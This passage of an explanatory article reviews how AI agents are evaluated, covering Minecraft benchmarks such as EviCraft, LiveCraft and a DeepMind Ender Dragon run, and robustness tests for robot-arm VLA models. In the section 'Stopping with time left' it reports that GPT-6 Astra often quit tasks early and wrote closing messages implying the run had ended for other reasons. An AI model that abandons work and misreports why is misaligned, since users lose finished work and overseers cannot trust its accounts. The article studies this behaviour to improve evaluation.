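| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 93.8 | 113.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 69.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 54.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

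Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest model under either rule. But its perception-only Survival score is lower than the full-map scores of the three mid-sized "Flash" models, and slightly lower than the full-map score of the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B. Comparing Kimi's perception-only score with GLM's full-map score could therefore rank them the wrong way round. The smallest model gained little from the map, and its Survival gain could be chance. It rarely got far enough to need a diamond, so knowing where one was didn't help.

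The three Flash models reached the diamond in 32% to 40% of perception-only runs and 76% to 94% of full-map runs. The rules made much less difference before that point. Even with perception only, these models made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs, usually with more than 40 minutes left. They also had written advice on the depths where diamonds occur and how to dig for them. Doubling the time raised DeepSeek's perception-only diamond rate from 32% to 46%, still far below the 90% it achieved with the full map in half the time.

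The rules differ in range, memory and whether solid blocks hide what is behind them, so Yi and colleagues varied these separately. Almost all of the advantage comes from seeing through solid blocks. When the perception-only agent could do this and nothing else changed, DeepSeek closed 93% of the score gap and GLM closed 96%. Letting the agent remember every block it had seen made almost no difference, and neither did limiting the full map to a radius of 32 blocks.

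The Discovery results fit this explanation. For the five larger models, the full map raised the number of item types that depend on ores and other underground materials by 27% to 93%, but it raised the number that come directly from surface blocks by only 7% to 15%.

These comparisons are limited because all six models used the same reference agent, with the same prompt, tools and written advice. A different agent might search better. Yi and colleagues also ran DeepSeek in a second, simpler agent with two sets of tools. The full map raised its score by 44 points with one set and 55 with the other, compared with 37 in the reference agent. But agents built on Mineflayer, such as Voyager, can't run in EviCraft unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Voyager's published performance depends on hidden map data.

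### Starting at each stage

Yi and colleagues split the Survival task into eleven stages and ran DeepSeek on each one separately, so that early failures wouldn't hide how the agent does at later steps. The agent started each stage in a suitable place with the supplies it needed, such as an iron pickaxe for the diamond stage, and had 30 attempts under each rule.

Five stages required no search for a hidden target. Four of them involved gathering and crafting with materials from the surface, and in the other the agent had to build a portal from supplied obsidian and enter the Nether. Over these five stages, the agent succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with perception only and 149 of 150 with the full map. In the five stages that required a search, it succeeded in 41 and 125 of 150:

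| Stage | Time allowed | Successes, perception only | Successes, full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an iron pickaxe | 10 minutes | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Make a diamond pickaxe | 15 minutes | 11 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Collect ten obsidian | 10 minutes | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Find a Nether fortress | 15 minutes | 7 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Find and open the End portal | 20 minutes | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

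The remaining stage was mostly about fighting. The agent started in a fortress and had to get blaze powder by killing blazes, flying creatures that shoot fireballs. Knowing where the blazes were helped little when the agent couldn't survive meeting them. The agent succeeded in 2 attempts with perception only and 7 with the full map, and died in all the others.

In the full runs with perception only, DeepSeek never entered the Nether, but it rarely obtained obsidian, so those runs hardly tested whether it could build a portal. When given the obsidian in the isolated stages, DeepSeek built a portal and went through in 28 of 30 attempts.

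A success rate from an isolated stage isn't a general measure of ability either. DeepSeek made an iron pickaxe in half of its isolated perception-only attempts, but in 92% of its full runs under the same rule. The isolated attempts gave the agent ten minutes and ended if it died, whereas the full runs gave it an hour and let it return after death. The isolated attempts also started in a cave with a particular set of supplies, a situation that a normal game might never produce.

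All the isolated attempts took place in one world, so the rates partly reflect where that world's diamonds and fortresses are. GLM, the only other model to run the search stages, succeeded in 29 of 150 attempts with perception only and 105 of 150 with the full map, which is the same pattern with lower success rates.

### Could anyone find the diamond?

If the perception-only rule hid so much that no player could find a diamond in 15 minutes, the agent's failures would be weak evidence about its ability to search. Yi and colleagues therefore asked 30 volunteers to try the diamond stage once each, with the same supplies, time limit and commands as the agent. The volunteers knew the basic rules of Minecraft but had not practiced with the interface. They succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts and ran out of time in the other eight. The model succeeded in 11.

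This shows that people can usually find the diamond with the permitted information. It is weaker evidence that people search better than the model, because the model received the known blocks as data while people saw them as a three-dimensional picture, which makes an unexplored tunnel much easier to notice. The comparison also covers only one stage in one world. Even so, the full-map agent succeeded in all 30 attempts, more than the volunteers did, so its score would be a misleading measure of how well it searches.

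In the diamond stage, the agent travelled a median of 66 blocks per attempt with the full map and 163 with perception only. Yi and colleagues show one attempt of each kind from the same starting point. With the full map, the agent walked about 35 blocks, mined ore at three nearby sites and finished in just over a minute. With perception only, it travelled about 466 blocks and never found a diamond.

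### Hiding the map from the model alone

Developers have tried to keep hidden facts from the model. According to Yi and colleagues, the agent ADAM removes these facts from its planning model's input, and MineLand tells the model to look up only blocks in view. Another agent, MP5, restricts both the model's input and the answers it gets to its questions. But in the released code of all three, the tools still choose targets from the game's map data.

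To see how much this matters, the team kept the perception-only rule for the model's input and its direct questions but gave the tools the full map. They measured the effect as the share of the original gap that came back:

R = (score with open tools − perception-only score) / (full-map score − perception-only score)

For DeepSeek, R = (165.6 − 139.6) / (176.8 − 139.6) ≈ 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.92. For GLM, R was 0.98, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.21. DeepSeek reached the diamond in 80% of these runs, compared with 32% when its tools had access only to perceived facts.

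Much of this came from one command, which digs a tunnel until it reaches a given type of block. DeepSeek called it 851 times, and 737 of those calls returned a target's coordinates before breaking any block. When the team restricted only that lookup, DeepSeek's R fell to 0.48, so other tools were also supplying hidden facts.

For someone who will use the agent with the same tools on an ordinary server, the tools are part of the agent, and a diamond found with their help is a real success. But the result may not hold on a server that replaces buried ores with fake stone, where the same lookup would find nothing. It is also poor evidence that the agent could find an object by looking for it. Yi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state which facts can enter at each of the three places. With that information, a reader can tell whether a diamond rate includes the search.

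### Memory from an earlier run

EviCraft forbids agents to bring in facts about the test worlds, because a saved note with the coordinates of a diamond would let an agent walk straight to the diamond, even with perception-only tools. Agents may still use general knowledge, such as recipes and the depths at which ores occur.

MC-EvoBench addresses the same problem for agents that are supposed to improve with experience. Song and colleagues reset the world and inventory between an earlier task and the final one, and let only one declared product of the earlier experience carry over, which in their experiment was a text memory. They also barred positions and routes from carrying over. Both tasks used the same world seed, so a remembered location would still have been correct after the reset.

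The agent was a version of Jarvis-1 in which a language model plans and STEVE-1's policy acts. After each stage, it saved a short record of the instruction, its plan and the outcome, and could consult up to four of these records when planning later.

The final task might still go better by luck, or because any extra text in the prompt changes the plan. To check for this, Song and colleagues compared four conditions, in which the agent had no memory, a memory of related tasks, a memory of unrelated tasks, or a memory of the related tasks attempted in reverse order. In the last three, the agent had played for the same number of steps beforehand. The table shows the average share of stages passed in the final task, over five runs per condition.

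| Earlier related task and final task | No memory | Related | Unrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch planks, then acacia planks | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wooden axe, then wooden shovel | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Stone pickaxe, then stone shovel | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related experience never beat having no memory on this measure. Compared with the average of the unrelated and reversed conditions, it was 5 percentage points better for the planks and no better for either shovel. Removing one run would make the 5-point difference negative.

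Five runs are too few to rule out a benefit, though. For the planks, the 95% confidence interval for that 5-point difference runs from −72 to +82 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a large improvement.

The agent also had few successes to remember, because it passed only 8% to 15% of the stages while building up the related memories. In the benchmark's longer chains, which didn't test memory, versions of Jarvis-1 with a language-model planner passed less than 3% of the stages, while the version without one passed 7.5%. The memory experiment therefore gives no good reason to believe that this agent improved with experience, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable agent could learn from tasks it had completed.

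## Defeating the Ender Dragon: one success and many failures in late 2026

In October 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported that four AI agents had defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss. In November, researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group published LiveCraft, a benchmark in which four leading AI systems played from screenshots while the game kept running. None of the systems completed any of the 29 tasks. The two results come from very different tests, though they seem to contradict each other on whether AI can play Minecraft.

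The dragon lives in the End, the region whose portal was the last milestone in EviCraft. To get there, a player has to make Eyes of Ender from blaze rods and ender pearls, follow them to an underground stronghold, and use them to open the portal inside. For years, researchers worked towards the harder goal of finding diamonds. Dreamer, an agent that learned by trial and error, needed around nine days of continuous play to find at least one. Scientific American reported that Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind VPT, saw killing the dragon as an even bigger target.

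### Twenty-seven hours and 605 deaths

Faldor and colleagues started four agents, all running Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, empty-handed in a randomly generated world. The researchers chose Easy difficulty, where monsters attack but deal less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger can't kill a player. The agents received a one-paragraph objective and their general instructions, but no advice about the game, ready-made skills or route.

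Each agent controlled its own player by writing programs. These used the Mineflayer library, which can locate blocks behind solid rock, and a plugin that plans paths around obstacles. The agents coordinated through the game's chat and a shared set of notes. Nobody assigned them roles, and they divided up the work themselves. When one died, others sometimes recovered its belongings.

The four agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then they had written 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and had died 605 times, mostly to monsters, or about once per player every eleven minutes. They took 10 hours and 43 minutes to get Eyes of Ender, and the fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, about half the run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, they eventually won the fight by stacking dirt to reach the crystals that heal the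 dragon.

So many deaths did not end the run because a player who dies in ordinary survival mode comes back, and the world stays as it was. The agents could fail, correct a program and try again for as long as the run lasted. In Minecraft's single-life mode, the same four agents would almost certainly have lost within the first hour or so.

The cost of the win also depends on which model price is used. Faldor and colleagues put the cost up to that point at about $520 at the model's introductory price and $1,040 at its standard list price. Tom's Hardware gave only the lower figure in its headline.

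The agents used no server commands, which could have given them any item. A fifth agent watched the session for cheating, and people reviewed a sample of the logs. Neither found any. The researchers could have paused the run but had no reason to intervene, although six server restarts interrupted play.

### What one win establishes

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run and state that it was the first launch they tried. A win on the first launch is much more informative than the best result of many launches. If the agents had only a 1% chance of winning, a team that launched them 100 times would still have a 63% chance of seeing at least one win (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), which it could then publish, whereas a first launch would have only a 1% chance of success. The win is therefore decent evidence that the success rate under these conditions isn't tiny, though one success in one attempt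 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as low as 2.5%. Some selection may remain, since a team whose first launch fails is less likely to write a paper about it.

This result shows only that the agents killed the dragon at least once. A single success can still be strong evidence of skill, though weak evidence of reliability, when the task is this hard to complete by accident. Random key presses would eventually break a log, but they have no realistic chance of killing the dragon. To win, the agents had to complete the whole chain of prerequisites at least once and keep repairing their own programs and plans for more than a day.

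The run also can't show which of its conditions mattered. One agent might have won alone in three days, or the team might have failed without a fourth player to fetch lost equipment. Nobody knows how the team would have done on Normal difficulty, or with a version of Mineflayer that reported only visible blocks. Gemini 4 Argon had also learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data, as Faldor and colleagues point out, so the result doesn't show how it would do in a game it had never encountered.

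Other agents had killed the dragon before, and Faldor and colleagues cite two community projects. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won in mid-September on Normal difficulty, using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. In the other, a planner and a separate model for choosing actions played a fixed world seed known from speedrunning, on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most hostile monsters. The DeepMind team describes its own run as the first completion, to its knowledge, that used only the standard library, without tools that people had written for the game or a world scouted in advance. Without those qualifications, the Opus 5 agent has the better claim to be first. It isn't clear which of these two wins is more impressive, because the Opus 5 agent faced stronger monsters but had better tools.

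### The road to the dragon in stages

In LiveCraft, Xie and colleagues include the same goal but also divide the route to the dragon into eight stages, from getting wood and shelter to the final fight. Each stage starts in a prepared world that contains what the agent needs. In the Nether stage, for instance, the agent receives equipment and a lit portal, and must return with blaze rods and ender pearls. The agent has two hours per stage and, as with EviCraft's separate stages, can still attempt later stages after failing an early one.

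In a ninth task, the mainline, the agent starts with no supplies, is instructed to defeat the Ender Dragon, and has ten hours to do it.

The remaining 20 tasks in the standard set are maps that Minecraft players built for each other, including mazes, obstacle courses and escape rooms. Each has its own rules, and knowing how to smelt iron helps little in most of them. A larger version of the benchmark adds another 50 maps.

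A separate program reads the game state and records which checkpoints the agent has met. Each stage has between 7 and 15 checkpoints, and the mainline has 76. The score is the percentage of checkpoints met. Like MCU's task progress, it isn't a success rate. On the maps, the agent earns up to 100 points for progress, such as getting out of one maze and into the next. A task counts as solved only if the agent earns full credit.

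### Three interfaces and two clocks

Xie and colleagues ran every task with three interfaces. With the screen interface, the agent receives a screenshot, then holds keys, turns the camera or clicks for up to 20 seconds before it gets another. The basic tools replace the screenshots with text and the keys with simple commands, such as mining one visible block within reach or crafting one recipe. They also keep a map of what the agent has seen. The high-level tools can find buried ore, walk to it and mine it in a single command, craft an item along with all its ingredients, and handle much of the dragon fight. Xie and colleagues adapted these high-level tools from the community project in which Opus 5 had killed the dragon.

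They tested each of the three interfaces with two clocks. With the real-time clock, the world keeps running while the model thinks. From the screen, thinking took an average of 14 to 45 seconds per reply, long enough for a zombie to walk up and attack. With the paused clock, the world moves only while an action is under way. The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the four systems, in all six settings.

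| Interface | Clock | Eight stages | 20 maps | Mainline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Real time | 30.3 | 10.8 | 32.9 |
| Screen | Paused | 38.4 | 5.4 | 40.8 |
| Basic tools | Real time | 51.2 | 28.4 | 48.7 |
| Basic tools | Paused | 81.0 | 31.1 | 59.2 |
| High-level tools | Real time | 98.9 | 39.6 | 89.5 |
| High-level tools | Paused | 94.1 | 40.2 | 96.1 |

In real time, the same model scored 30.3 on the stages when it played from the screen, 51.2 with basic tools and 98.9 with high-level tools. The last score means it missed exactly one of the 89 checkpoints, given how many each stage has. The other systems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-flash and GPT-6 Astra, also each gained at least 67 points when high-level tools replaced the screen.

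The tools helped much less on the maps. In real time, moving from basic to high-level tools raised Opus 5.5's stage score by 47.7 points but its map score by only 11.2, and the other three systems gained less than 4 points on the maps. The extra routines encode how to survive and reach the dragon, so much of the 98.9 comes from work people did in advance on this task. On the six maps that demand quick reactions, such as the obstacle courses, every real-time setting averaged 5 points or less, and the high-level tools can't make the model reply in time for a jump.

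Opus 5.5 with high-level tools and the paused clock (bottom row) was the only system to defeat the dragon on the mainline in any setting, and it did so within ten hours. LiveCraft doesn't count the run as solved because three of the 76 checkpoints remained unmet, though the run would have succeeded if the task had been only to kill the dragon.

The headline result, that no system solved any task from the screen in real time, also depends on the choice of tasks. It holds for the standard set of 29, but in the larger version, Opus 5.5 solved three of the 50 extra maps under the same conditions.

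All these figures come from one run per system, task and setting, on a fixed world seed. One badly timed death could account for the gap between 98.9 and 94.1, so the gap doesn't show that pausing the game makes Opus 5.5 worse. The evidence for the effect of the high-level tools is stronger because the effect is large and appears in all four systems. But every system attempted the stages in the same prepared worlds, so the scores partly reflect those worlds, as in EviCraft's isolated stages.

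Pausing the game while the model thinks can also put it at a disadvantage. LiveCraft limits real time, so pauses leave much less of the two hours for play. Playing from the screen, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got through 81 minutes of game time per stage in real time but only 7 minutes with pauses, and its score fell from 27.7 to 21.0. EviCraft avoided this problem by limiting game time instead.

### Seeing and acting

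Moving from the screen to basic tools changes both what the agent sees and how it acts. Xie and colleagues separated the two by testing mixed versions with the paused clock. These are the average stage scores for two of the systems:

| The agent sees | The agent acts with | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Keyboard and mouse | 38.4 | 15.8 |
| Text | Keyboard and mouse | 38.6 | 27.7 |
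| Screenshots | Basic tools | 32.6 | 16.0 |
| Text | Basic tools | 81.0 | 75.7 |

Replacing only the screenshots made no difference to Opus 5.5's score, and replacing only the controls lowered it slightly, but replacing both more than doubled it. A tester who tried only one change at a time might have concluded that neither vision nor control was limiting the model. Each change probably failed to help on its own because it left the other problem in place. A command to mine a block doesn't help much if the agent still has to pick out the block in a picture, nor do exact coordinates if it still has to aim with a mouse.

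When Xie and colleagues kept the screenshots and keyboard but added a text readout of the player's position, health and inventory, Opus 5.5's score rose to 55.8, well above its score with text alone. The screenshots evidently gave it information that the text lacked. The version that paired screenshots with basic tools also used a different camera, without the game's normal display, which may explain part of its poor results.

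### Stopping with time left

When the models played from the screen in real time, GPT-6 Astra came last, averaging 7.3 over the 29 tasks, compared with 17.0 for Opus 5.5. This was unexpected because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as state of the art at using computers and reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of that ability.

Xie and colleagues attributed the low scores to GPT-6 Astra ending sessions early. In all 16 of its stage runs from the screen, the model ended the session itself, after 5 to 56 of the 120 minutes allowed. Across the stages and maps in all six settings, it stopped early in 108 of 168 runs, typically after 15 minutes, and 63 of those runs scored zero. In one of them, on a map about surviving long falls, it stopped after 22 minutes so as not to "risk the remaining three lives", although unused lives earned no points.

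In its closing messages, it admitted that the objective was incomplete, but several of them read as if something else had cut the attempt short. In one, it reported that it couldn't finish smelting and crafting "before the run ended", but it had ended the run itself with 78 minutes left. A tester who relied on these messages would have recorded a timeout.

A short run doesn't always mean the agent gave up. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose the next step in real laboratory projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% with a median time of 5 minutes per task, while Opus 5.5 scored 40.5% with a median of 35 minutes. In Minecraft, however, an agent that leaves the game can't collect any more checkpoints.

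The effect of early stopping on scores is clearest in the mainline runs. With basic tools in real time, GPT-6 Astra quit after 31 minutes of the ten hours and scored 7.9. With the same tools and the paused clock, it played for the full ten hours and scored 43.4, within the range of the other three systems. Pausing raised the other systems' scores by at most 10.5 points, so the clock alone is unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's gain of 35.5 points. With high-level tools, it also played for all ten hours and again did about as well as the others.

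Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra scores low because it stops early, and that it gets as far as the other models when it keeps playing. Their results support this for the runs with tools, but less so for the runs from the screen. In one mainline run from the screen, with the paused clock, GPT-6 Astra used the full ten hours and met 12 of the 76 checkpoints. The other models met 13, 15 and 31. When the team slowed the world to a quarter of its normal speed, three of GPT-6 Astra's eight stage runs lasted the full two hours, yet its average was 16.6, compared with 22.9 to 34.0 for the other models.

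Extra time may help agents less when they play from the screen. Across the four systems, real-time stage runs with the screen interface earned 13.1 of their final 20.6 points in the first quarter and only 3.5 in the second half. In the second half, runs with basic tools gained 12.6 points and runs with high-level tools gained about 40. Quitting early therefore probably lost GPT-6 Astra many points when it had tools, and fewer when it played from the screen.

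When an agent abandons a two-hour task after 15 minutes, its failure is weak evidence about what it would have done in the remaining 105 minutes. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, GPT-6 Astra had often stopped trying. This is still a failure for someone who starts the agent and leaves it alone, because the agent hasn't killed the dragon when they return.

A person who wanted the task done could tell the agent to carry on. Testers looking for its best score could do the same by sending a fixed message whenever the agent stops with time remaining. The message would be part of the prompt, so they would need to report those results separately. They could also record how every attempt ended, as Xie and colleagues did, so that readers can tell whether an agent ran out of time, kept dying or gave up.

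### The two results under their own conditions

The DeepMind run and LiveCraft's results from the screen differ in nearly every respect that affects success:

| | Gemini 4 Argon run | LiveCraft, screen in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Success means | The dragon is dead | Full credit on a task |
| Start | Random world, empty-handed | Fixed seeds and maps; supplies in most stages |
| Players | Four, with shared notes | One |
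| Interface | Programs written with Mineflayer | Screenshots, keyboard and mouse |
| Time | Won after 27 hours 14 minutes | Ten hours for the dragon, two or three for other tasks |
| Deaths | 605 among four players | Run ends at 200 on the mainline, 50 elsewhere |
| Result | One win in one attempt | No task solved, with one attempt per system at each of 29 tasks |

LiveCraft also tested different models, not including Gemini 4 Argon. Its results don't imply that four Gemini agents writing programs should have failed, and the DeepMind win doesn't imply that one agent should succeed from screenshots. Faldor and colleagues themselves describe playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse as much harder.

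The mainline's ten-hour limit alone would have made the DeepMind run a failure. By then its four players had put in 40 hours of play between them but didn't yet have Eyes of Ender. Extra time probably wouldn't have helped the LiveCraft systems much, since they gained little in the second half of a run when playing from the screen. Better tools made a far larger difference, and Opus 5.5 killed the dragon alone when it had them.

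That win resembles the DeepMind one more than either resembles play from the screen, because in both cases software reported where things were and carried out the detailed movements. But the two wins measure different abilities, since Opus 5.5 could call routines that people had written for fighting the dragon, whereas the Gemini agents had to write their own. To find out how much of the gap between the two reports comes from the interface, a team would have to run Gemini 4 Argon from the screen, or give LiveCraft's four systems plain Mineflayer and let them write the programs, keeping the world, difficulty and time limit the same.

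## Robot arms: moved objects, changed poses and reworded instructions

The performance of robots that follow written instructions also depends heavily on their starting conditions. Many run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, usually for an arm. Developers train these models mainly on demonstrations, recordings of people steering a robot through a task.

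The most common test is LIBERO, a 2023 set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove or a can of soup in a basket. Its 40 test tasks form four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and testers usually run each task 50 times. Many models succeed in more than 90% of attempts. The model in *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) averaged 97.6% on a version with a fifth suite, which leaves little room for improvement.

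These scores are high partly because the test closely resembles the training, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. Each LIBERO test task has the same instruction, background, objects and success check as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, often by too little for a person to notice. A score of 97% is therefore a success rate on tasks the robot has practised, with the same wording and nearly the same starting positions. That may be enough for a factory where parts always arrive in the same place, but it is weak evidence of how well the robot would work in a kitchen where people move things.

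### Seven ways to change the scene

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the LIBERO tasks in *LIBERO-Plus* and changed one condition at a time. The last column of the table shows the average drop in success rate across the ten models and model versions they tested.

| Condition | Change | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, moved around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°, or turned by 2° to 10° | 62 points |
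| Robot's starting pose | Joint positions shifted by 0.1 to 0.5 | 60 points |
| Image quality | Blur, fog or distortion | 40 points |
| Objects | Extra objects added, or the target moved or turned | 30 points |
| Lighting | Different colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 30 points |
| Wording | Instruction rewritten by a language model | 25 points |
| Background | New textures for the room or work surface | 23 points |

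If the joint shifts are in radians, the usual unit, the largest is about 29°. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for a camera turned by 2° but not for one moved to twice the distance. The average drop of 62 points depends on the mix of large and small changes in the test, so it doesn't measure the effect of someone bumping the camera.

The averages also hide large differences between models:

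| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Objects | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

π0-fast scores lowest of these four models on the original tasks but highest when the camera moves. UniVLA scores highest from a changed starting pose and lowest when the objects change. A buyer who expects the camera to move would therefore choose a different model from one who expects the arm's starting pose to vary, and the original scores would not help either buyer choose.

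Some of the difference comes from the interface, because OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the test moved only the camera that watches the whole scene. A version trained without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8% of attempts after the scene camera moved, compared with 59.7% for the version with it.

Moving the target object caused a large drop in performance, whereas adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to several models. Fei and colleagues suspect that the models had learned where the target usually is instead of what it looks like.

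Zhou and colleagues' tests support this. When they moved objects more than 0.2 units in the simulator, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding. A stronger model, π0.5, still sometimes succeeded at shifts of up to about 0.4 units. In another test, they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing. The arm grasped the soup. When they left the spot empty, the arm still reached there and closed its gripper on nothing.

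The headline drop in scores, from above 90% to 0%, applies only to the hardest changes, which moved objects or altered the task, and even then not to every model. When objects were moved in the Goal suite, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two models scored zero. Changes to the objects' appearance, the wording of the instructions or the background usually lowered scores less.

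### Two changes at once

In an ordinary room, several conditions differ from training at the same time. Fei and colleagues therefore applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 repeated trials. They measured the interaction as a covariance, but whether the result is positive or negative comes down to a simple comparison. It is negative when

s(both) < s(first) × s(second) / s(neither)

where s is the success rate with the changes in brackets. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% with the camera moved and 45% from a new pose. If each change cut success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, the robot would succeed in 0.60 × 0.45 / 0.90 = 30% of attempts with both. A lower figure means that the changes make each other worse.

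Fei and colleagues consistently found that this model performed worse under two changes together than a tester would predict by measuring each change separately and multiplying the effects.

### When the words make no difference

Rewording the instruction hurt performance less than most other changes, which might seem to show that the models understand many phrasings. Some of the rewrites were demanding, such as one that called a plate "the flat surface used for holding food".

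Fei and colleagues checked this interpretation by deleting the instruction. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often without an instruction as with one. The deletion clearly reduced its success only in the Long suite. They then told the arm to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, and changed the success check to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original target.

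Rewording an instruction leaves the correct action unchanged, so a steady score can come from a model that understands every version or from one that ignores them all. For example, a robot that always picks up the soup will pass however someone phrases a request for soup, and will fail only when they ask for something else. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying would distinguish these two kinds of model.

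Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm made nearly the same movements as before. This also suggests that the words had little influence, but it is weaker evidence than the test with the swapped target. Picking up soup when the instruction asks for sauce is a mistake, but nobody has defined what a robot should do with a meaningless instruction, so carrying on with a familiar task isn't clearly wrong.

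Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore language, but their own numbers don't support a claim that strong. π0 lost 33 points when the instructions were reworded and the original OpenVLA lost 50, whereas a model that ignored the words would have lost nothing. The wording evidently affected these models, even if they didn't reliably use it to choose which object to pick up. *LIBERO-PRO* is also inconsistent on this question, describing severe sensitivity to slight paraphrases in its introduction and apparent stability in its results. The robot model mentioned earlier, which managed to "fire up the stove" but rarely to "turn on the stove", was clearly reacting to the words too.

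### Scores in 2026

Robustness has improved considerably since those tests. *LIBERO-Plus* turned the seven kinds of change into a fixed benchmark of 10,030 task variants, after removing many that most models could already solve. The best existing model in the original paper succeeded on 69.6% of them. In October 2026, *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 80.0% for a model with no extra training for the changed scenes, compared with 96.8% on standard LIBERO. *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on standard LIBERO for another such model.

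ΔWAM's success rate was 96.2% when the arm started in a changed pose. None of the existing models in the 2025 paper exceeded 46.2% on that part of the benchmark, so not all models share this weakness, though it once looked general. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult for ΔWAM.

Some improvement can come from training on the kinds of change that appear in the test. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, which raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training had included camera angles within 5° of those in the test. Success from a changed starting pose, which the new demonstrations hadn't varied, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The overall score doesn't show which test conditions resembled the training.

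The RoboSeed model succeeded 83.9% of the time with reworded instructions, and ΔWAM succeeded 91.2% of the time. Like the older results, these are ambiguous, because a model could score well by recognising the task from the scene. A swapped-target test would be needed to tell whether the models used the instructions.

Papers also test on different samples of the benchmark. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses 1,506 variants (15% of the total), with one attempt at each. At a success rate of 80%, chance can move a score from a sample this size by about two percentage points in either direction, so a two-point lead over a score from another paper may be due to chance.

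### Matching the start on a physical robot

A simulator can restore a scene exactly, but on a real table somebody has to put everything back by hand. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) shows how much small differences can matter. Two policies each tried to fold a T-shirt five times from each of five starting arrangements, and they succeeded 72% and 80% of the time overall. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had happened to start from the easy arrangements more often, it would have looked far better than the other.

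After the lab was reorganised, the researchers reran the first policy from four of the same arrangements. It failed all eight attempts, having earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. At its old success rate of 65%, a set of eight attempts would all fail less than once in 4,000 sets. Something other than the shirt's position must have changed, such as the lighting or the background. The researchers could detect this only because they had reused the same arrangements.

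The Toyota Research Institute's LBM team took similar precautions in a much larger study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The team tested large behavior models, which are robot policies trained on many tasks, mainly to find out whether a policy trained on many tasks and then on one particular task does better than one trained only on that task.

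To match starting positions, an operator moved the objects until they lined up with a picture of the desired scene, which software laid over the live camera image. The team then ran every policy once from that start, in random order, and restored the scene after each attempt. They finished all the policies before moving on to the next start, so any change in daylight during the afternoon affected them about equally. The trials were also blind, meaning the person running and scoring them didn't know which policy was controlling the robot.

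The study included 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 attempts for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation, each combination usually had 200 attempts. Other staff rechecked about 27% of a larger set of real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases.

To express uncertainty, the Toyota team first treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updated this with the results. After k successes in n attempts, this gives a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution over the possible rates. With 25 successes in 50 attempts, 95% of the distribution lies between about 37% and 63%, so even 50 careful trials leave a wide range. With 100 successes in 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. The calculation also covers only one trained copy of each policy, and a second training run might produce a better or worse one.

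When the team compared several policies, they used a stricter threshold for each pair to keep the overall chance of wrongly finding a difference to about 5%. Each extra comparison adds another chance of this error, and three policies require three comparisons.

Policies first trained on many tasks did better on average across tasks. In simulation, their lead was statistically clear on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions, so testing only under normal conditions would have missed much of the benefit.

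The absolute success rates are less informative because they partly reflect the study's design. The team deliberately made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates around 50% so that differences would show. They note that they could raise or lower the rates by narrowing or widening the range of starting positions.

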